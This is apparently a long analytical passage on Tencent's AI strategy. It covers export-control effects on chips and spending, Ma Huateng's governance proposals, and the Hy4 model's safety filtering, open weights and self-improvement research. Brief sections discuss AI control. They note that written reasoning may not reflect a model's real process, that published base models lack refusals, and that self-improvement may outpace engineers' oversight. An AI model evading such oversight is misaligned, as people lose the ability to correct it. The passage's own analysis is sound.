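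Mitchell said he saw no impact on the cloud business, because it mainly runs finished models. He was speaking two days after the rule came out and one day before it took effect, so this was a forecast. He also said Tencent was pulling out of some computing contracts it had prepaid because of the recent changes, so the rule had already reduced Tencent's supply of computing.

Reports differ on how confident Lau was about Chinese chips. In 郑's account, he said domestic suppliers can fully support inference. In Ganglani's, he said they should be able to cover it, particularly for Tencent's smaller and more efficient models. 钛媒体's *腾讯：可能需要更长时间才能推出下一个版本模型* (2026) reports him saying only that they will gradually take part in it. Ganglani's account fits best with Mitchell's remark that Tencent could run inference on a "surprisingly limited number" of domestic chips, since Mitchell's example was Hy4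 flash, which Tencent built to be cheap.

The claim is technically plausible. Training runs one job across thousands of chips, so slow chips or connections hold up the rest. User requests are separate jobs, which a company can spread across many weaker machines. So it is harder to say whether China can make enough chips.

Alibaba, which faces the same rule and designs its own chips, was less relaxed. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the day after Tencent's call that the new controls would affect next year's products and services and that supply was uncertain. He suggested that cloud revenue growth could slow from 53% in the latest quarter to between 30% and 45% before recovering by 2028. Alibaba doesn't expect production at its chip division, T-Head, to ramp up until 2027 or 2028.

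Wu said T-Head's current chips could already fully support the training of very large models, whereas Lau expected a delay. Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, which gives Wu a reason to praise its chips. But he had no such reason to warn about supply, so his warning is evidence against the idea that domestic chips will ease pressure on the cloud business in 2027. Tencent may need fewer of these chips per request than Alibaba, but neither company has published figures that would show whether it does.

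Tencent is the largest shareholder in Enflame (燧原科技), a listed Chinese company that designs AI chips for data centres. It is also Enflame's largest end customer, accounting for 77.58% of its direct sales in 2025, according to 东方财富网. Tencent was therefore already buying domestic chips before the new rule. The percentage is a share of Enflame's sales, so Enflame could still supply only a small part of the chips Tencent uses. Enflame also hasn't shown that other buyers would choose its chips, since it sells mostly to its largest shareholder. As an investor, Tencent gains if Chinese companies have to buy Chinese chips, so it has a financial interest in its president's prediction that they all will.

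### Lau's case for 2028

Lau asked investors to wait for 2028, when he expects Tencent's finances to improve markedly. He gave three reasons, according to Yicai Global. First, Tencent will have finished the main build-out by the end of 2027 and can keep using what it has built to train models and produce tokens. Second, equipment will be expensive in 2026 and 2027 but should be much cheaper by 2028. Third, computing efficiency is doubling every year, so the same machines will do more work.

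The share price fell 6.71% the next day to its lowest of the year, about 44% below its price at the start of the year. 中国企业家 blamed the fall in profit and worries about chip supply. The fall in profit can't have been much of a shock. Haitong International had forecast a 5% drop, mainly because of AI costs, and Morgan Stanley had expected 10% growth excluding AI, compared with the actual 8%. The bigger surprises were revenue, about 3 billion yuan below expectations, and capital spending, 26 billion yuan above them.

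Not all analysts want Tencent to spend less. Liu Gang of the investment bank CICC argued before the results that Hong Kong's leading internet companies were behind other AI developers in investment, model research and turning AI into revenue. On that view, Tencent's problem is that it started late and has achieved less with the money it spent.

The premise about the build-out is the most doubtful. Tencent plans a much larger successor to Hy4, and it will find it hard to stop buying if its rivals are still buying in 2028. The US rule could also delay some purchases. Even if capital spending falls on time, profit will recover more slowly than cash flow, because accountants spread the cost of a machine over the years it is used. Depreciation of property and equipment was already 12.0 billion yuan in the third quarter, up from 7.3 billion a year earlier, and machines that Tencent buys in 2027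 will still be adding to it in 2028.

It is reasonable to hope that equipment will get cheaper, because shortages of memory and other components have pushed prices up and such shortages usually end. But if Chinese companies all have to compete for a limited supply of domestic chips, prices in China could stay high after they have fallen elsewhere.

Cheaper equipment would also weaken another of Lau's arguments. In August he told investors that AI offered "clear downside protection", because Tencent could make a profit just by renting out its computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Tencent Q2 revenue climbs 11% on AI-driven ad gains* (2026). Managers said then that they could resell capacity bought months earlier at a gain of more than 30%, but wouldn't. By November Tencent had started reselling some of this capacity. Ma said the company had given more computing power to outside customers,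 GPU rental revenue rose more than 30% in a quarter, and cloud revenue grew 35% over the year. That is good news for Tong's division after the rationing of 2025. But the profit depends on scarce computing power, and if equipment gets much cheaper in 2028, rents will fall too.

The evidence for the efficiency gains is better. Hy4 flash is far cheaper to run than Hy4, and Mitchell said that Chinese chips now produce many more tokens than Tencent had thought possible a year earlier. "Doubling" may be too exact, since 钛媒体 reports Lau saying only that efficiency rises quickly each year. But rivals are also getting more out of their machines and can use the savings to cut prices. If the price of a token halves whenever output doubles, the same machines earn no more than before.

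On the November call, JPMorgan analyst Alex Yao asked whether the cheap flash model would drag down the average price of tokens in WorkBuddy. Lau replied that flash was meant to win customers and the stronger models to make money from them, and he mentioned users who spend as much as 40,000 yuan a month on tokens. The 2028 case therefore depends on Hunyuan staying good enough for people to pay extra for it, and the chip limits are delaying its next version.

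## Ma on AI governance, from the National People's Congress to human control

From 2013 to 2023, Ma was a deputy to the National People's Congress (NPC), China's national legislature, whose nearly 3,000 members meet in Beijing each March. As a deputy, he had a formal way to ask for rules.

Deputies can put forward an idea as a bill or a suggestion, and English-language newspapers tend to call both proposals. A bill needs the backing of a whole delegation or at least 30 deputies and can lead to a vote, while a suggestion needs only one deputy. Officials pass a suggestion to the responsible ministry, which has to reply, normally within three months, but doesn't have to do what the deputy asks.

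Ma had submitted 37 proposals in seven years by March 2019, Yicai Global reported. They are good evidence of what he wanted officials to hear, but because they were suggestions, they do little to show that he changed anything.

### What Ma asked for

In 2018 Ma wanted the government to help spread AI through traditional industries, which was industrial policy rather than regulation. In March 2019 he asked for faster work on 5G networks and for more cloud platforms in industry, finance, government, medicine, education and transport. Tong's division, which Tencent set up in October 2018, had much to gain from these proposals.

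Ma also submitted a proposal on ethics that year, arguing that a lack of regulation had led to the misuse of new technology. He wanted China to issue national ethical guidelines and speed up lawmaking on data, AI and gene editing. He also called for China to take an active part in writing international rules and to teach the public about the ethics of technology. China's innovation strategy and its digital businesses "cannot live without technology ethics", he wrote, as quoted by Meng (2019) in *China’s tech billionaires back ethical rules to guide development of AI*. Robin Li, the head of Baidu, submitted a separate proposal with special emphasis on AI.

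A scandal four months earlier probably explains both the pairing of gene editing with AI and the timing. He Jiankui, a scientist working in Shenzhen, Tencent's home city, had announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies.

Ma's request for faster lawmaking is the easiest to check. The NPC's Standing Committee had already put laws on data security and personal information on its five-year plan in September 2018, and it passed both in 2021. Ma can't take much credit for them, since they were already planned when he asked. His requests were also general, and concerned who should write the rules much more than what the rules should require of a company like Tencent.

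### Available, reliable, comprehensible, controllable

Ma had been more specific about AI itself at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in September 2018, where he said it should be available, reliable, comprehensible and controllable. Tencent's researchers developed these four words into an ethics framework called ARCC.

In that framework, AI is available if as many people as possible can use and benefit from it. It is reliable if it works safely and withstands attack. People should be able to comprehend how a system reaches its decisions, and humans should stay in charge of it and be able to prevent serious harm.

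Comprehensibility has become much harder to achieve since then. In 2018, a company selling AI to a hospital might have had to explain why a program flagged a scan. Hy4 uses billions of parameters for each token, and nobody can yet follow the whole computation well enough to explain why it gave one answer rather than another. A model can write out its reasoning, but that doesn't always accurately reflect how it reached its answer.

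### Out of the legislature

Ma left the NPC when its new term began in March 2023, about three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. His proposals there predate the current generation of AI, so it would be a mistake to read his 2019 text as a position on chatbots or agents. China's rules for generative AI services took effect that August.

The NPC doesn't explain why a deputy fails to return, so newspapers offered their own reasons. Most pointed to the government's crackdown on internet platforms, which had begun in late 2020 and hurt Tencent's games business. Some also saw a shift in official favour from internet companies to makers of chips and other hardware. Robin Li and William Ding, the head of the games company NetEase, lost their seats on the national advisory body at about the same time. Lei Jun, whose company Xiaomi makes phones, remained an NPC deputy. These cases fit both explanations,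 but Ma had served two full terms, and ordinary turnover may be part of the explanation.

Ma was out of favour only temporarily. In February 2025 he attended Xi Jinping's meeting with leading entrepreneurs in Beijing, along with the founder of DeepSeek. Ma was not among the six business leaders who spoke, so his attendance is evidence of Tencent's standing with the government but not of his views on AI.

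### Three principles for staff

In the LinkTime notes of November 2026, in the text published by 凤凰网科技, Tencent's management office said people now worry about whether AI will be safe and whether it will harm them. It said Tencent would make "human-centred" AI on three principles: AI must benefit people and society, it must be controlled by humans, and it should strengthen human creativity.

The first two principles are close to "available" and "controllable" in the 2018 framework, while creativity is new. The new list has no equivalent of "comprehensible", the standard that would be hardest for Tencent's current models to meet, though Tencent may simply have wanted a shorter list for a speech to staff.

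The second principle, that AI be "controlled by humans", doesn't rule out misuse, because a criminal who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers is a human in control of an AI. The first principle has to cover misuse. The second is about the danger that an AI acts against the wishes of the people responsible for it, but it doesn't specify how much control is enough to prevent that. Someone who approves every step of an agent's work controls it much more closely than someone who can only switch it off. Tencent's office agent, WorkBuddy, is useful largely because nobody has to approve every step.

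The creativity principle is hard to test. The same notes describe WorkBuddy as "your employee" and say Yuanbao could become everyone's adviser on decisions. People may well become more creative if AI takes over their dull work, but they may also stop practising skills they used to need. Tencent doesn't say how it would tell these effects apart.

According to the notes, Tencent is investing so heavily in AI because of these principles. Elsewhere they give a blunter reason, that a company that doesn't embrace AI will be overturned by it. Both reasons could be true, but a company facing that threat would have to invest whatever its principles were.

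### Does safety need many kinds of AI?

Just before the three principles, the notes make a stronger claim, that the world needs diverse AI to make AI safe, but they give it one sentence and no supporting argument. Tencent's *Unlocking AI for All and Bringing Value Within Reach* (2026) reports that Tong argued against "one big super system" at Davos, but his case was about usefulness to customers, not safety.

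"Diverse" most likely means AI from different makers with different values, because it follows a sentence in the notes about Tencent having core values of its own. It could also mean other things, such as different designs or sizes.

On that reading, there is a reasonable argument for having several companies make AI models. If the whole world relied on one company's model, a single hidden fault could do damage everywhere at once, and that company would have enormous power over everyone else. With several makers, people could compare answers, use one model to check another, and switch if one went wrong.

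For this to work, the models have to fail in different ways. That is only partly true, since developers train them on much of the same text with similar methods. The extra developers also must not add more danger than they remove, and this assumption is the weakest part of the argument.

An attacker needs only one dangerous model and can choose which one to use. Suppose ten companies each have a 5% chance of releasing a model that would give serious help to an attacker. If those chances are independent, there is about a 40% chance that at least one company will release such a model (1 − 0.95¹⁰). So a diversity of models is a decent protection against shared faults and concentrated power, but it can make misuse worse unless the other models are good enough at defence to compensate.

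Tencent's notes contain no answer to this objection. The closest reply comes from Yao Shunyu, the chief AI scientist, but it concerns the slightly different matter of openness. Chinese companies often publish their models for anyone to download, while American companies such as Anthropic have argued that developers must keep the most advanced ones closed. Yao countered that open models can also help strengthen defences, according to BigGo Finance's *Tencent AI Chief* (2026).

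He has a point about computer security. A small software project can run an open model on its own machines, find its own flaws and fix them before anyone attacks. Whether defenders gain the advantage depends on how quickly they act, and many organisations are slow to install fixes. The reply is much less convincing for biology, because a vaccine against a new virus takes months at best. Yao himself warned that AI's biological abilities may be more complex to manage than its cyber abilities.

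The diversity claim also suits Tencent's interests. If safety requires many developers, then Tencent contributes to safety by building another large model, and American rules that slow Chinese developers make the world less safe. The claim may still be true, but Tencent's interest in it is a reason to want more than one sentence of support.

### What Tencent did with Hy4

Tencent released Hy4 a week before LinkTime, so the model is a fair test of what the leaders told staff. The company said it recognised the risks of advanced cyber and biological abilities and was committed to "a more responsible approach" to training and release, according to Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026). A series of AI-driven cyberattacks around the world had raised fears about such models. Moonshot AI had also limited the hacking abilities of its newest model a month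 earlier.

Tencent filtered Hy4's training data on computer security, keeping defensive material and taking out material on exploiting flaws, reverse engineering and breaking into systems. BigGo Finance describes this as "removing" Hy4's hacking abilities, but Reuters says only that Tencent meant to limit them. The weaker wording is much more plausible, because being good at programming involves a lot of knowledge that is useful for hacking, whatever the training data leaves out.

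Defensive work can also help attackers. 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了！抢先实测操作微信、3D建模* (2026) reports that Tencent's defensive data included the production of proofs of concept, which demonstrate that a flaw in a program is real. Defenders need these demonstrations to know what to fix, but attackers can start from them too.

To assess biological risk, Tencent had its own experts review records of Hy4's work. They found that the model had a strong grasp of basic biology but limited ability to turn that knowledge into workable experiments. They did not find that it significantly lowered the barrier to causing biological or chemical harm, 智东西 reported. BigGo Finance reported Tencent's conclusion as "far below high-risk thresholds".

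That is somewhat reassuring, but the reviewers worked for Tencent, and whether they found a danger depended on how hard they looked. The finding also reflects Hy4's weakness as much as Tencent's caution. Hy4 was clearly behind the leading models at designing open-ended experiments, and Tencent says it will keep expanding its training to close the gap.

Yao expects the gap in biology to close soon. At a science symposium that autumn, he said that AI's cyber and biological abilities would reach "a threshold where they can actually cause harm," and that all Chinese companies and all open-source AI companies had to take this very seriously. According to BigGo Finance, he expected faster drug development along with the risk of bioweapons and new pandemics. BigGo's article is unsigned and doesn't name the symposium, but the warning fits other statements at the time. Tencent, Huawei and Alibaba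 had just helped draft a safety report for the World Internet Conference, which warned that AI's growing skill at tasks such as designing pathogens could create major risks to public health.

Yao also described plans for an "autonomous science lab" that could run complex experiments from start to finish. Tencent argues that Hy4 is safe in biology because it can't yet turn knowledge into working experiments, but the lab would need AI that can. If the project succeeds, Tencent won't be able to make the same argument for a later model and will need another safeguard.

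### Publishing the weights

On 20 November Tencent put Hy4's weights (the model's parameters) on four public sites. It published a system card with them, setting out the model's safety tests, their results and the known risks, according to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯混元开源Hy4* (2026). Tencent (2026) had promised both on 4 November. Outsiders could then check the company's claims against the card and test them on the model itself.

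While Hy4 ran only on company servers, Tencent and its partners could watch for abuse and cut off users. Tencent can't take back the weights it has published, and anyone who downloads them can run the model privately and retrain it. Tencent also published the base model, the version produced by pre-training, before the company teaches it to follow instructions. Developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests at that later stage, so a base model has little protection against misuse.

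This makes filtering a sensible choice for an open model. Removing a model's refusals does not unlock knowledge it never acquired. A capable group could still retrain Hy4 on the missing material, so filtering only makes misuse harder, and Tencent cannot make it any harder after the model is released.

The team's usual attitude to releases fits badly with this. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview*, the notes to the version whose weights the team published in August, says, "We would rather ship early and hear what breaks." That is a good policy for the faults listed there, such as the model's habit of checking its own work too often, because users report them and the next version corrects them. But a dangerous ability would remain in every copy people had already downloaded.

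### Human control and a model that improves models

Hy4 is also Tencent's first model that can operate a computer through its screen, which gives the second LinkTime principle some practical meaning. In a test by 智东西, it navigated WeChat on a PC and posted a comment. When a regional block stopped it from downloading a document, it searched for the information elsewhere and told the user about the restriction instead of inventing the contents. The reviewer found that it rarely acted without permission in office work. This is a good sign, but one reviewer's ordinary tasks can't show how the model would behave under pressure or if someone tried to misuse it.

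Tencent's research with Hy4 raises a harder question about control. Tencent says the model is entering the next stage of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI helps build better AI. Working with a research agent called Hyra 2.0, Hy4 found bottlenecks in Tencent's pre-training system. Its changes let a smaller model of the same design train 20.1% faster.

The gain was in speed, and Tencent's engineers could measure it and reject the changes, so this was far from a model redesigning itself without supervision. But as AI does more of this work, the engineers will have to approve changes they understand less well, and keeping humans in control will take more than the power to reject changes. In its announcement, Tencent said its safeguards focused on cybersecurity and biology, and it listed the self-improvement work among Hy4's achievements in scientific research.
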